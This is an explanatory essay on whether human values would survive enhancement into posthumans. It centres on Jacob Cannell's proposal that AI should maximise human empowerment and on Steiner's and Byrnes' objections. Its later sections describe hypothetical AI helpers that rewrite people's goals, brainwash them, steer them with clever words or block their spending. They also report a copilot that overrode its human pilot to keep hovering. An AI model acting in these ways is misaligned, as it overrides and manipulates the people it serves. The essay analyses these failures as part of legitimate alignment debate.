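# Would human values survive the enhancement of humans into posthumans?

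## Terminal values, enhancement and empowerment

Human enhancement is the use of technology to increase people's capacities, for example by lengthening healthy life, improving memory and reasoning, or deepening what they can feel. Philosophers ask whether it can work, whether the resulting lives would be good, and how it would affect society and people's aims. People whose abilities grew far beyond the human range might come to want different things. One fear is that they would stop caring about most of what they care about now and would want power, or a wide choice of options, for its own sake.

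An imaginary woman, Ana, loves music and her friends. At forty she has a treatment that improves her memory, and she likes the result. Over the next two centuries she has hundreds more treatments, agreeing to each one after considering it with the mind she has at the time. By the end she is rich, healthy and cleverer than anyone alive today, but she has not listened to music for decades and sees her old friends only when they can do something for her. When one of them asks what her wealth and skill are for, Ana answers that they will help her to get more. She is not unhappy and does not want to go back.

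In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) tells a story that begins in much the same way but ends differently. The enhanced person hears structure in music that was inaudible before and feels more warmth towards loved ones. At 170, this person is inventing new art forms and playing elaborate games with friends. Some old attachments are still lost, as new friends and weightier subjects replace weekends in the pub talking about football. Bostrom wants to show that some posthuman lives would be very good, and he sets aside risks and social consequences, so the story makes a happy ending conceivable but doesn't show that it is likely.

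Did Ana lose anything? Her behaviour alone cannot settle it, because several quite different changes in her would produce the same behaviour.

### What she wants, and what she wants it for

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something they want because it helps them get something else. The usual way to tell them apart is to keep asking why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), someone thinks it is good to help people in need because it is good for their needs to be met, which is good because it brings them pleasure, and eventually the answer is that this "just is" good. That entry is about what is in fact good, which it calls "intrinsic" value; the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* lists "terminal" as a synonym. The question here is the psychological one of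 where a given person's chain of reasons stops.

For the young Ana it stopped at music and friendship, among other things. For the old Ana it may stop at capability, or it may still run on to music by a longer road. Three possibilities need separating:

| What changed in Ana | Why she skips tonight's concert | What would bring her back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her beliefs about means | She has worked out that a century of saving will buy far more music and far more time with friends | Evidence that the saving will not pay off |
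| Her time horizon | A concert two hundred years away now counts for almost as much with her as one tonight | A concert tonight that costs her no later ones |
| Her terminal values | Music no longer matters to her except where it is useful | No amount of music; only an offer of more capability |

If only Ana's beliefs about means have changed, she has lost nothing by her own standards, provided the new beliefs are true. The case is harder if her time horizon has lengthened. Her discount factor, the weight she gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now, has then moved closer to 1. If she always finds it worth waiting a little longer, she may never get to the concert, though she loves music as much as ever. If her terminal values have changed, the young Ana would consider the result a loss, but the old Ana would not. Such a change counts as value drift if the earlier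 self did not choose it and might reject it.

The young Ana's judgment should not settle the question. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it after getting to know it perfectly and thinking about it as clearly as possible. On that theory, a person can already hold values that she has not yet discovered. The test is then whether the young Ana would want to want the life of endless acquisition if she were fully informed about it. Perhaps some people would. But the old Ana's contentment is poor evidence that the young Ana would have agreed, since the treatments may have produced that contentment.

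People of ordinary abilities already turn means into ends. John Stuart Mill used money as an example in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He argued that nobody has any original reason to want money more than a heap of shiny pebbles, yet in many people "the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it". The desire to possess money can keep growing while the desires that money was meant to serve fade, which is a fair description of Ana. Mill thought that power and fame work similarly, though they also bring some immediate pleasure, and that in some people the desire for them outgrows every other. He explained this by association, in which people connect a means so often with the things it brings that they come to want it directly.

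Mill did not regard this as a corruption. He thought life would be poor if people could not acquire new ends, and he objected to the love of money or power only when it does more harm than good to the general happiness. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of things good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also includes power, along with friendship, love and aesthetic experience. A taste for power is an ordinary human one, so the thing to fear is that it would crowd out everything else on the list. Mill's misers show that this can happen, but they are no evidence that greater intelligence or a longer life would make it more common.

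### How far the enhancement goes

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who opposes the more ambitious forms of enhancement, distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement. According to a review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, moderate enhancement takes an ability to a level within or close to what human beings can now reach, such as giving a seventy-year-old the memory of a thirty-year-old. Radical enhancement takes an ability far beyond that level, such as enabling someone to read and perfectly recall every book in the Library of Congress. Agar accepts that the border between the two may be vague, and Ana's many small steps could take her across it without any single step seeming to do so.

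The distinction between moderate and radical enhancement matters for ethics, and it also affects what evidence is available. Researchers can learn something about how motives respond to moderate changes from educated people, people on medication and people recovering from illness, but nobody has undergone a radical change. Bostrom draws the same line in his story, where the early gains fall within the natural human range and the person can still find ordinary human company.

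Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. He names three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the ability to understand and appreciate music. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to situations and other people. The question of whether human values would survive concerns posthumans who descend or develop from humans, though other beings might also fit the definition.

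Under Bostrom's definition, a single posthuman capacity is enough to make someone posthuman. A person with an ordinary mind who stayed fit for five hundred years would qualify, and so would Ana, for her reasoning alone. The definition doesn't specify what a posthuman wants. Someone who gained enormously in one capacity could even qualify while declining in another. If the treatments destroyed Ana's ability to enjoy music or to feel for her friends, she declined in a capacity on Bostrom's own list. If she still has these abilities but doesn't care to use them, her capacities are intact and her values have changed.

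The extreme case is the upload, a person's mind running on a computer. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom describes uploading as replicating the detailed computational processes of a particular brain in a computer, which presupposes that a computation can carry a mind. He mentions back-up copies and travel at the speed of light among the advantages. Uploading matters for values because someone could copy an upload, run it faster, or edit it. Editing could change motives far more directly than any drug or schooling, and copying would let one person's motives spread through a population in a way that no parent's can.

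### Counting options in bits

Part of this debate uses "empowerment" as a precise substitute for the loose word "power". In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could guide any organism or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. They noticed that a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks rank and a person seeks money, and that each of these brings more options. Players of the board game Othello also do better on average when they have more moves available.

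Klyubin and colleagues treated acting as a kind of signalling, because simply counting actions ignores that different actions can have the same result and one action can have various results. The agent "sends" a sequence of actions into the world and "receives" whatever its sensors register some number of steps later. If the agent picks its actions according to certain probabilities, the mutual information between the actions and the later sensor state is the average amount of information, in bits, that the later state gives about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can have over all possible ways of setting those probabilities, which engineers call the capacity of a channel.

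Suppose Ana is in a corridor with eight doors, each of which is certain to lead to a different room. If she is equally likely to choose any door, anyone who sees which room she enters can tell which door she took, which gives log2 8 = 3 bits of information. No other way of choosing gives more, so her empowerment over that one step is 3 bits. It would still be 3 bits if eight more doors led to the same eight rooms. If instead two of the original eight doors led to the same room, there would be seven distinguishable results, and her empowerment would be about 2.8 bits. It would be zero if every door led to the same room or if chance alone decided where she ended up.

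Later authors have often measured the channel to the state of the world instead of to the agent's own sensors, keeping the rest of the calculation the same. Jacob Cannell (2022) gives a reason in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay about making AI safe: a mirror gives an agent much more influence over what it sees but no more influence over anything else.

Empowerment doesn't depend on what Ana wants. Suppose her friends are playing music in one of the eight rooms. If that room were replaced with an empty cellar that she could tell apart from the other seven, her empowerment would still be 3 bits. Suppose also that each door locks behind her and leaves her nothing further to choose. Ana would walk in if she wanted the music, but a being that wanted only empowerment would do best to stay in the corridor, since walking in uses up the options. The measure counts only what an agent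 could do, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction*. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point by calling it a measure of possibility, "not actual reward". Klyubin and his co-authors knew this, and gave the example of a creature living in total darkness that can make a flash visible to its own eyes. It would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were useful.

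The gap can be very wide. A panel that switches a thousand lamps on and off independently gives its user 1,000 bits of empowerment, while a panel with eight buttons that each deliver one of the eight things the user might want gives only 3. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove more generally, in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give them wide control over things irrelevant to every goal, even when it could have made every goal attainable.

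Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of human power that adds up how reliably a person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty again scores 3 bits. This fixes the problem with the lamps. The score does not depend on which of the eight goals the person actually has, and Heitzig and Potham intend this because they think actual goals change and are hard to identify. Both measures can therefore go up while a person's terminal values disappear.

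### From a common means to a single end

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different terminal values would seek the same means, such as resources, survival and options. A lover of music and a lover of mountains both have reason to want money and a long life. The claim predicts that an enhanced Ana would gather power, but she could still be gathering it for the sake of her friends. Something further would have to happen for her to want nothing but power, and there are three main ways it could.

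An outside agent might change people's values. In a comment on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner considers an AI whose only aim is to make him powerful. The AI would have a reason to oppose his other goals, because he might spend his power on them. Its solution would be to "rewrite me into just wanting to be very powerful, as an end goal". Anyone rewritten this way would end up with the same goal, whatever their original values were.

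People might also do it to themselves. Steiner compares self-modification to water running downhill. Each change follows the preferences a person has at that moment and slightly alters the preferences that will judge the next one. Some water stops in a nearby pond. Some joins a river and reaches the sea, and since many rivers reach the same sea, nothing there shows where the water started. Ana's story above follows this pattern, with consent at every step. The analogy describes how things might go, but it can't establish whether minds actually change this way.

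In the remaining route, the population's values change even though no individual's do. Cannell expects societies of uploads to compete for resources, and the competition to favour values connected with empowerment. Suppose that one upload in a hundred cares only for power, that these uploads increase their numbers by 10 per cent more than the others in every round of copying, and that copies keep the values of their originals. After a hundred rounds they make up over 99 per cent of the population, and music lovers are rare even if none of them has stopped loving music. This result depends on the advantage lasting and on nobody limiting the copying.

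Cannell thinks that empowerment is the one value that would survive enhancement, because every other value needs it, and he mostly welcomes the prospect. Steiner and other critics reply that an agent that pursued empowerment for us would erase the aims that made power worth having. Bostrom thinks that posthuman values could be a fuller form of our own. They disagree about how long-term our present values are and whether competition or drift is strong enough to erode them. Whether human values would survive also depends on what happens to motives when minds change, whose values count as human, and when it is right to change what somebody wants.

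## The case that empowerment is the lasting core of human values

Cannell's case for welcoming posthumans who value power starts from a limit on what brains can compute. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, so an ideal animal would choose every action to leave as many as possible. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell estimates how far ahead a person would have to plan to do this. Reproduction comes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, after birth. The brain's fastest synchronised rhythms run at about 100 cycles per second, so if each cycle counts as a step, the plan would have to cover some hundred billion steps. A brain that runs on 20 watts can't plan that far ahead.

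An animal can, however, pursue more immediate goals that usually help it reproduce later. Health, food, allies and knowledge of the surroundings would have helped almost any ancestor, whatever happened next, because they all leave an animal able to do more. Klyubin and his co-authors suggested in 2005 that a drive towards having more options could speed up evolution. An animal gets very little feedback from natural selection during its life, but its options change constantly, so a drive that tracks them can guide it from hour to hour. Salge and colleagues point out that pain does a similar job, since it makes a burned animal move away from the fire without estimating its chances of survival.

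Cannell then argues that empowerment is behind most of what people want. Curiosity comes early, because a newborn can't control anything until it has learned what happens when it moves. Status matters because much of what a person can do depends on other people. Video games are fun, on this view, because they offer an exaggerated version of growing control. The main exceptions he recognises are sexual attraction and the love, empathy and altruism that bind people to family and allies. He thinks even these overlap with empowerment, since children can help their parents live longer.

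Posthumans who are uploads would not need sex to reproduce, so the drives that served sexual reproduction would lose the function that kept them in place. Cannell expects those drives to be among the most likely to change. Empowerment would keep its function, since uploads would still need means to achieve their ends, and he expects competition among uploads to favor it too.

### Not knowing what you will want

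The essay opens by asking readers what they would like to become in a thousand subjective years, or a million. Hardly anyone knows, and Cannell treats that as a reason to want options. Suppose Ana can buy a permanent seat at the concert hall, or put the same money into a fund to spend later on whatever she likes best then. The fund has costs, so it will give her only 80 per cent as much enjoyment as a seat gives a music lover. If there is a 5 per cent chance each century that she stops loving music, the fund becomes the better choice after five centuries, when the chance that she still loves it has fallen below 80 per cent. After a thousand years, that chance is about 60 per cent.

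In the comments under his essay, Cannell argues more generally that errors in predicting a person's values compound over time, so a helper that is honest about its uncertainty has to prepare for a very wide range of possible values. He claims that, for a large class of values, this amounts to maximising the person's empowerment. The claim depends on the person giving the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. It also depends on how empowerment is measured, since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that channel capacity can favour wide control over things that serve no goal.

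Ana's calculation supports less than Cannell wants it to. The fund is worth having only because she will one day spend it, so she has reason to want options as a means. The calculation also assumes that any later enjoyment is equally good, whatever she has come to enjoy by then, and the young Ana may disagree. If she cares about music, and not just about her future self's satisfaction, she might reasonably buy the seat hoping it will help keep her interested in music.

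### What Cannell concedes

Cannell's essay proposes that advanced AI should try to empower people instead of learning their values in detail. Such an AI would have great influence over what people became. Cannell grants that fully optimising for empowerment "may eventually change us or strip away some of our human values", but he thinks it clear that most would remain. He bases this on the evolutionary argument. If most human drives derive from empowerment, an AI that promotes empowerment has little reason to remove them.

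Cannell answers "yes and no" to whether the AI would alter people's brains to make them more productive and less interested in sex, games or company. At first it would gain more by improving itself, though it might well use clever words to steer people towards greater power. Later, human minds could become the limit on human empowerment, which would give the AI a reason to change them. He expects such changes to be in people's long-term interest, because nearly every long-term aim benefits from greater ability. That argument is persuasive for a better memory, but much less so for a change that makes Ana more able by removing something she wants, such as the concerts that take up many of her evenings.

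His safeguard against drastic change is identity. To work out how much power Ana will have in two hundred years, the AI must first find Ana in the future it predicts. If she has died, her empowerment is zero. If the AI has turned her into someone else, that person's power doesn't count as hers. Preserving her identity is therefore part of the task and needs no extra rule.

How much this protects depends on the standard for whether someone is still Ana. A standard that required her to keep her love of music would protect it, but one based on continuous memories would count the old Ana of the earlier story as the same person. Cannell admits that recognising a person's future self is a problem, and that people disagree about whether an upload would be the same person. Steiner's objection, that an AI might rewrite people within whatever limits it had, applies to any changes the standard allows.

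Most popular kinds of video game seem to Cannell to exploit the pleasure of gaining control, so he doubts that moderate fun is a waste from the standpoint of empowerment. He expects that an AI that redesigned uploaded minds would keep fun or improve it. But he says an AI that served a fixed list of people might try to end reproduction, although one that served humanity in general would have less reason to.

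He also accepts that some pleasures reduce a person's power, which is why the title says "almost". His example is an expensive meal eaten at home alone, whereas a meal with friends turns money into social standing. For the near future he would have the AI learn what people actually value, and he would use empowerment for the long run. He adds that posthumans could have nearly any sensory pleasure whenever they liked without giving anything up, so the conflict between pleasure and power would matter less to them.

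### The behavioural empowerment hypothesis

This case rests on a scientific claim that Salge and colleagues call the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, evolution produced organisms that, when they have no specific goal, "behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". In their first example, most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. People similarly prefer being rich, healthy and free to being poor, sick and imprisoned. Salge and colleagues think that these are all preferences for being prepared, and that empowerment measures preparedness.

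The weak version of the hypothesis is that natural behaviour tends to lead to highly empowered states, by whatever mechanism. Salge and colleagues also mention a strong version, in which organisms actually compute their empowerment, but they don't propose it for living things. They say the work so far is not conclusive. Support would come from showing that agents driven by empowerment act like animals in similar situations, that changes in empowerment predict what animals do, and that the situations people call preferable tend to be highly empowered ones.

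The first kind of support comes from simulations. In a maze where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, its empowerment depends on how many squares it can reach, as Ana's did on the number of rooms. In two steps from the middle of an open floor, it can reach 13 squares, or 3.7 bits. From the end of a narrow corridor, it can reach only 3, or 1.6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore heads for open, central places. Cannell lists other empowerment-seeking agents that used keys, escaped predators and learned to walk. He notes that these simulated worlds are simple and that the agents often had an accurate model of them from the start. The results show that the drive would produce sensible behaviour if an animal had it.

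The human evidence comes mostly from games and control tasks. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues let adults and children play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal and no visible score. Players who unlocked more achievements also had higher empowerment and visited a wider variety of situations. The researchers found no such link with information gain, a measure of how many new things a player tried. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

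This is a correlation, and part of it may come from how Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment. They added up the influence each player had experienced over all the situations reached, and gave almost no credit for anything the player had not tried, so someone who gets further in the game will tend to score higher whatever their motive. The journal version, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, summarises several studies that provide better evidence because they look at choices. In an alchemy game, Brändle and colleagues found that adults favoured elements that opened up more reactions. Melnikoff and colleagues linked empowerment to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery.

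Cannell's account of curiosity is weaker. Salge and colleagues say that they did not design empowerment to make agents explore. An agent that knows little about its world but already has high empowerment is satisfied by this measure, whereas a curious agent would explore. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) compared a reward modelled on empowerment with one modelled on information gain. The empowerment reward also seemed to encourage exploration, but the study calls for more research before anyone treats the two as alternatives. Curiosity may serve empowerment, or it may be a separate drive that happens to be useful for gaining it.

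Even if the hypothesis were well confirmed, it would leave out much of what people fear losing, because it describes what organisms do when they have no specific goals. Ana's love of music and her affection for particular friends are specific goals, and the hypothesis does not predict whether she would give them up for more options.

### Why a drive evolved and what a person wants

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, noticed that Cannell's account of human drives can be read in two ways. When Cannell says that the drive for status derives from empowerment, he could mean that people are born wanting empowerment and learn that status is a way to get it. Or he could mean that people are born wanting status, and that the genes for this spread because status tended to bring power and power tended to bring descendants. Byrnes finds the second reading plausible and firmly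 rejects the first. On the first reading, people would not really want fun at all, which seems to him plainly false, since children play for fun long before they could know that playing will make them more capable.

Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second. Empowerment is too complex to calculate, so evolution produced approximations that would work early in life, such as curiosity and fun. He made an exception for things like money, whose usefulness people learn quickly.

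Byrnes (2022) takes the objection further in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, arguing that a quick temper may make someone safer because others learn not to provoke them, but they don't lose their temper for that reason and may never see the connection. Fear of heights keeps people from disabling falls, so one could call it an approximation to empowerment or, equally, to genetic fitness, but neither label explains how the fear works. Byrnes also thinks Cannell's list of exceptions is too short because it includes too little about raising children.

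In replies printed in the same essay, Cannell partly returns to the first reading and says that the drive for status is not innate. He argues that infants learn to control their limbs through a general mechanism for gaining control over whatever matters, and that this mechanism works the same way for a parent's beliefs as for the position of an arm. Children soon find that what their parents think has a huge effect on their surroundings, so they try to influence it. Byrnes strongly believes that the drive is innate, and the two don't resolve the disagreement. They disagree less about complexity. Byrnes proposed that a full description of a human's built-in rewards might take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell thought that sounded reasonable.

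Neither account of status would show that people want it for the sake of power. A taste for sweetness presumably spread because sugar supplied energy, yet people who know that a diet drink contains no energy still want it for the taste. And if children learned to want status as a means, they could still come to want it for itself, as Mill's misers did with money. To find out what people want now, we have to look at cases where a drive and the pursuit of power favor different choices. One commenter on the essay mentions tourists who board a submarine, giving up most of their options for the length of the trip. Cannell answers that they are exchanging money for knowledge and a good story to tell. That may be true of some of them, but if every apparent sacrifice of power counts as an exchange for another kind of power, no choice could count against the theory.

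The distinction between origin and motive also weakens Cannell's forecast about which values will last. He ranks values by how closely they served empowerment among our ancestors, whereas posthumans will live in very different conditions. Fear of heights served empowerment well, but a fall would do little harm to an upload with back-up copies. Even a drive that was central to empowerment in the past could be useless to an upload, so the values would have to be ranked again for the new conditions, and nobody yet knows where friendship would rank.

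This also affects Cannell's most hopeful comparison. Selection for one simple thing, the spread of genes, produced all the variety of human life, and he expects posthuman society to be just as varied. But on the account he mostly accepts, that variety arose because people could not evolve to calculate their fitness and evolved many separate wants instead. An engineer who could edit an upload's motives directly might not need to give it many separate wants.

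### Helping someone whose goals are unknown

Whatever people's motives are, giving them options might still be the best way to help when their aims are unknown. Cannell cites a small-scale test of this idea, *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), which trained software assistants to help a "leader" program without telling them its goal. The assistant's reward depended on how much choice the leader had. The simplest measure of choice was the number of different states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, called the horizon. Another measure, which took less computation, was based only on how evenly the leader spread its next move over the available moves. Both measures are closely related to empowerment.

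In one small grid, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end whose entrance the assistant could block. The researchers tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. With long horizons and the higher discount factor, the assistant held the door open in the first grid and stayed out of the way in the second. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, it failed to open the door. With short horizons and the higher discount factor, it blocked the dead end, keeping the leader from the apple, because a dead end offers few choices.

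Looking further ahead solved the problem in this grid because the leader could walk back out of the dead end. In so small a grid, looking twelve steps ahead is effectively the same as looking ahead without limit, so visiting the apple doesn't reduce the leader's long-run options, while blocking the way does. An assistant still would not help Ana join her friends, no matter how far ahead it looked, because the door to their room locks behind her.

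The assistants also did well in harder tests. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the assistant did about as well as one that Franzmeyer and colleagues had trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three assistants protected a leader from three pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the assistants shared its reward. This is probably because the leader's choice rises and falls at every moment, whereas the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. In another test, which didn't involve movement, an assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. Consumers went without what they wanted about 34 per cent of the time when the handouts were random, but only 7 to 8 per cent of the time when the assistant maximised choice. Assistants trained on the consumers'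 real preferences did about as well as those that maximised choice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call these "initial steps" and warn that increasing someone's choices is not strictly guaranteed to serve their goals. The experiments support the idea that options help an agent whose goals stay fixed. But the leader wanted the same thing throughout, and the assistant had no means of changing it. The experiments therefore could not have detected a loss of goals, which limits their relevance to posthuman values.

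Later work has made the method more practical. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced an estimate of a person's influence that scales to larger problems and focuses on the states the person may want to reach. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to programming. Its assistant writes the longest stretch of code that a language model can predict with enough confidence, then stops so that the programmer makes the design decisions.

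*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that serves one user can reduce a bystander's empowerment if it often enough chooses actions that give the user more options and the bystander fewer. Cannell hopes to avoid this harm by having AI empower humanity as a whole, but he leaves open how the AI should add up the power of different people.

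## The case that raising human power could erase human goals

The software assistants in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments could open doors and hand out resources, but they could not change what the leader wanted. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI able to change what people want, if built only to make them powerful, would have a reason to get rid of their other goals. Steven Byrnes developed a similar objection, first in the comments under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* and then in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. Cannell replied at length to both Steiner and Byrnes.

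### A helper that is against spending

A helper that values only Ana's options would count every concert she pays for as a loss, even if she thinks the music is worth the money. The helper could obstruct each purchase, but it would do better to make her want power for its own sake, because she would then guard her options without supervision.

A saint saving to feed the hungry would lose her goal as surely as a sadist saving to torment them. Steiner says the same would happen even to a machine designed only to make paperclips, and that its goals would be "all rinsed away by a convergent instrumental goal".

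His image of many rivers reaching one ocean describes this loss, which can also be measured in bits. Suppose each person starts with one of eight equally common goals. If they all keep their goals, learning what someone wants at the end gives 3 bits of information about what she wanted at the start. If they all end up wanting power, it gives none.

Cannell counters that the future keeps branching, like a growing tree or water flowing away from the ocean. As he understands it, instrumental convergence means only that a narrow set of paths leads past the obstacles to a good future, and each agent's paths depend on where it starts.

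He is right that the same means can serve different ends. A saint and a sadist might both save for a century and then do opposite things with the money. But their lives diverge when they start spending, which Steiner's helper opposes.

### Would the helper have any reason to change her goals?

Cannell calls Steiner's claim obviously incorrect. He says a helper that cares only about Ana's long-term power "has no incentive to change your long term utility function", because it doesn't care what her values are. He argues that if Ana's discount factor is close enough to 1, the plan that is best for her power is also best for her goals, whatever they are.

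This overlooks a difference between Ana and her helper. Suppose Ana is gathering power for the sake of music, and someone offers her a treatment that would make her richer but indifferent to music. She has good reason to refuse, because she would no longer spend the money on concerts. Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of reason goal-content integrity. A helper that wants only her power has no such reason. Ana and the helper would agree about her health, money and education, but they would disagree about changes to her motives, which are the changes in dispute.

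In a footnote, Cannell allows one exception, which is that the helper might have an incentive to change Ana's discount rate to match its own. He thinks she would still be very different from a paperclip machine. But she could lose the music if she put off every concert for a later one. Cannell partly accepts this, saying that without something to preserve people's identity, an AI of this kind would want them to make constant sacrifices for the long term.

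Steiner agrees that an empowering AI could reasonably include this safeguard, but he doubts it would protect much. The AI would look for the future being with the most control that still counted as Ana. If Ana can lose a few attachments and still pass the test, an AI that searches thoroughly will remove the ones that limit her power most.

Steiner also gives a version of his objection that does not require the helper to change Ana's goals. The helper would try to erase the effect of her goals on the world, and its design would determine whether it changed them or stopped her from acting on them. His example is a person who wants to die. Cannell replies that an AI that truly sought Ana's power would also give her power over itself, so it could not erase the effect of her goals. That would protect her if she received the power while she still had other goals to use it for.

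### Monday and Tuesday

Byrnes compares two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday, to use for the rest of her life. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be more power-hungry, which makes her better at acquiring resources from Tuesday onwards. The first case is good and the second is bad, but she ends up with more power in both, and Byrnes could not see how a formula for empowerment would distinguish them.

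Cannell answers that the second plan would waste effort, because an AI that surpasses humans can, almost by definition, create wealth for Ana more effectively than it could turn her into someone who creates it. This addresses the motive of making her more productive, but not Steiner's motive of stopping her from spending, since she can still spend whatever the AI earns for her.

In his later essay, Byrnes calls people's terminal goals T (he lists truth, beauty, friendship, love, fun and kittens, among others) and the power they would seek as a means P. An AI that wants people to end up with as much P as possible does not want them to "cash in" their P for T, or even to want to. Byrnes notices that it seems contradictory for an AI that favours human power to stop humans from using it. He explains that having power now includes being able to give up power later, for instance by spending money.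 So an AI that always wants people to have power later never wants them to have it now, no matter how much time passes.

Cannell proposes giving the AI a deadline for maximising human power. If mass uploading will become feasible in 2048, for example, people could build the AI to maximise the power they hold in that year. Its goal would not depend on how they spend that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that an AI with this stable goal would not have the problem he described. Cannell would go further and replace the single date with a continuous schedule, in which the AI learns how people discount the future and what they enjoy in the short term.

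Byrnes also argues that an AI that promoted human power would have reason to preserve friendship and trust only while they made people more powerful. Both help people to cooperate, but if a clever system of automatic contracts managed cooperation better, people might be more powerful without feeling any trust or friendship. Byrnes would still consider that a terrible result. He expects a capable AI to find the cases where friendship and power conflict and to make sure that posthumans want power in those cases.

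Steiner makes the same point with an analogy. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI could arrive at human values by seeking surprising compressibility, meaning newly noticed patterns that let it describe what it observes more briefly. Music contains such patterns, but whatever contained the most of them would not be music. Similarly, friendship may bring more power than loneliness, but an AI seeking the greatest possible power might not choose it.

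Cannell thinks the AI would probably leave these desires in place, for some combination of three reasons: it would directly model short-term wants such as fun and friendship, it would use a conservative definition of humanity, and its designers would control how it discounted the future. All three are additions to the goal of empowering people. Byrnes welcomes them, but he suspects that if they were good enough, empowerment would become unnecessary or even harmful as a goal in its own right. The AI could instead aim at human flourishing and empower people because that helps them flourish.

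### A calculation with 64 units

Part of the difficulty is that "empowerment" does not specify which calculation the AI performs. Byrnes had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. He would prefer people to write down a formula first, and a small example shows how much depends on which formula they choose.

Suppose Ana has 64 units of wealth, and each unit adds one distinguishable outcome to those she can bring about. She can then bring about 64 outcomes, which is log2 64 = 6 bits. Left to herself, she spends half of what she has each year. If the helper rewrites her to save, she keeps everything.

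| Years from now | If she spends half each year | If the helper rewrites her to save | Gain from rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 units, 6 bits | 64 units, 6 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 32 units, 5 bits | 64 units, 6 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 16 units, 4 bits | 64 units, 6 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 8 units, 3 bits | 64 units, 6 bits | 3 bits |

A helper that predicts what Ana will actually do and scores her power three years from now gains 3 bits by rewriting her. It would gain nothing if it scored only what she could do starting from today, because she could save all 64 units whether or not she is inclined to, which makes her score 6 bits either way. Klyubin and colleagues' definition uses this second method. It takes the largest value over every way of choosing actions, so her actual habits don't affect the score.

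On that measure, Cannell is right that there is no incentive to change Ana. But a helper has to choose between actions by comparing their results, and if those results include Ana's power next year, it must predict what she will do in the meantime. The AI Cannell describes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* does make predictions, since it has to find Ana in the future it forecasts.

We can use the same numbers to test his other replies. Suppose the helper does the work itself and doubles Ana's wealth every year. If she goes on spending half, she has 64 units after three years, or 6 bits. If the helper has rewritten her, she has 512 units, or 9 bits. Rewriting her still gains 3 bits, because it leaves her with eight times as much whether or not the helper adds to her earnings. Extra earnings remove the incentive to rewrite her only if her spending becomes a trivial share of what she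 owns. If she had a million units and spent 32 a year, rewriting her would gain about 0.0001 bits over three years, and even a tiny risk of damaging her mind could outweigh that. The prospect of a very rich posthuman future therefore helps Cannell's case.

His deadline also helps, but only after it has passed. If the helper has to maximise Ana's power three years from now, her spending in the fourth year doesn't affect its objective, but it still gains 3 bits by making her save until the deadline. With a continuous schedule, the gains in the table add up to 6 bits over three years. If each year counts for half as much as the year before, the total falls to about 1.4 bits, so discounting the future weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

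The example assumes that rewriting Ana takes no effort and that the helper has no other rule against it. Changing her patience alone would produce every figure in the table, even if she still loved music, and that is the one change Cannell concedes the helper might want to make.

### The copilot that would not land

Some experimental evidence suggests that a helper of this kind can interfere with the use of power. In *Assistance via Empowerment*, Du and colleagues (2020) trained a software copilot to help a human pilot in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft without crashing. The copilot's training combined the game's ordinary reward with a term for the pilot's empowerment. One commenter on Cannell's essay reports that when the empowerment term had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A craft has more options in the air than it does near the ground.

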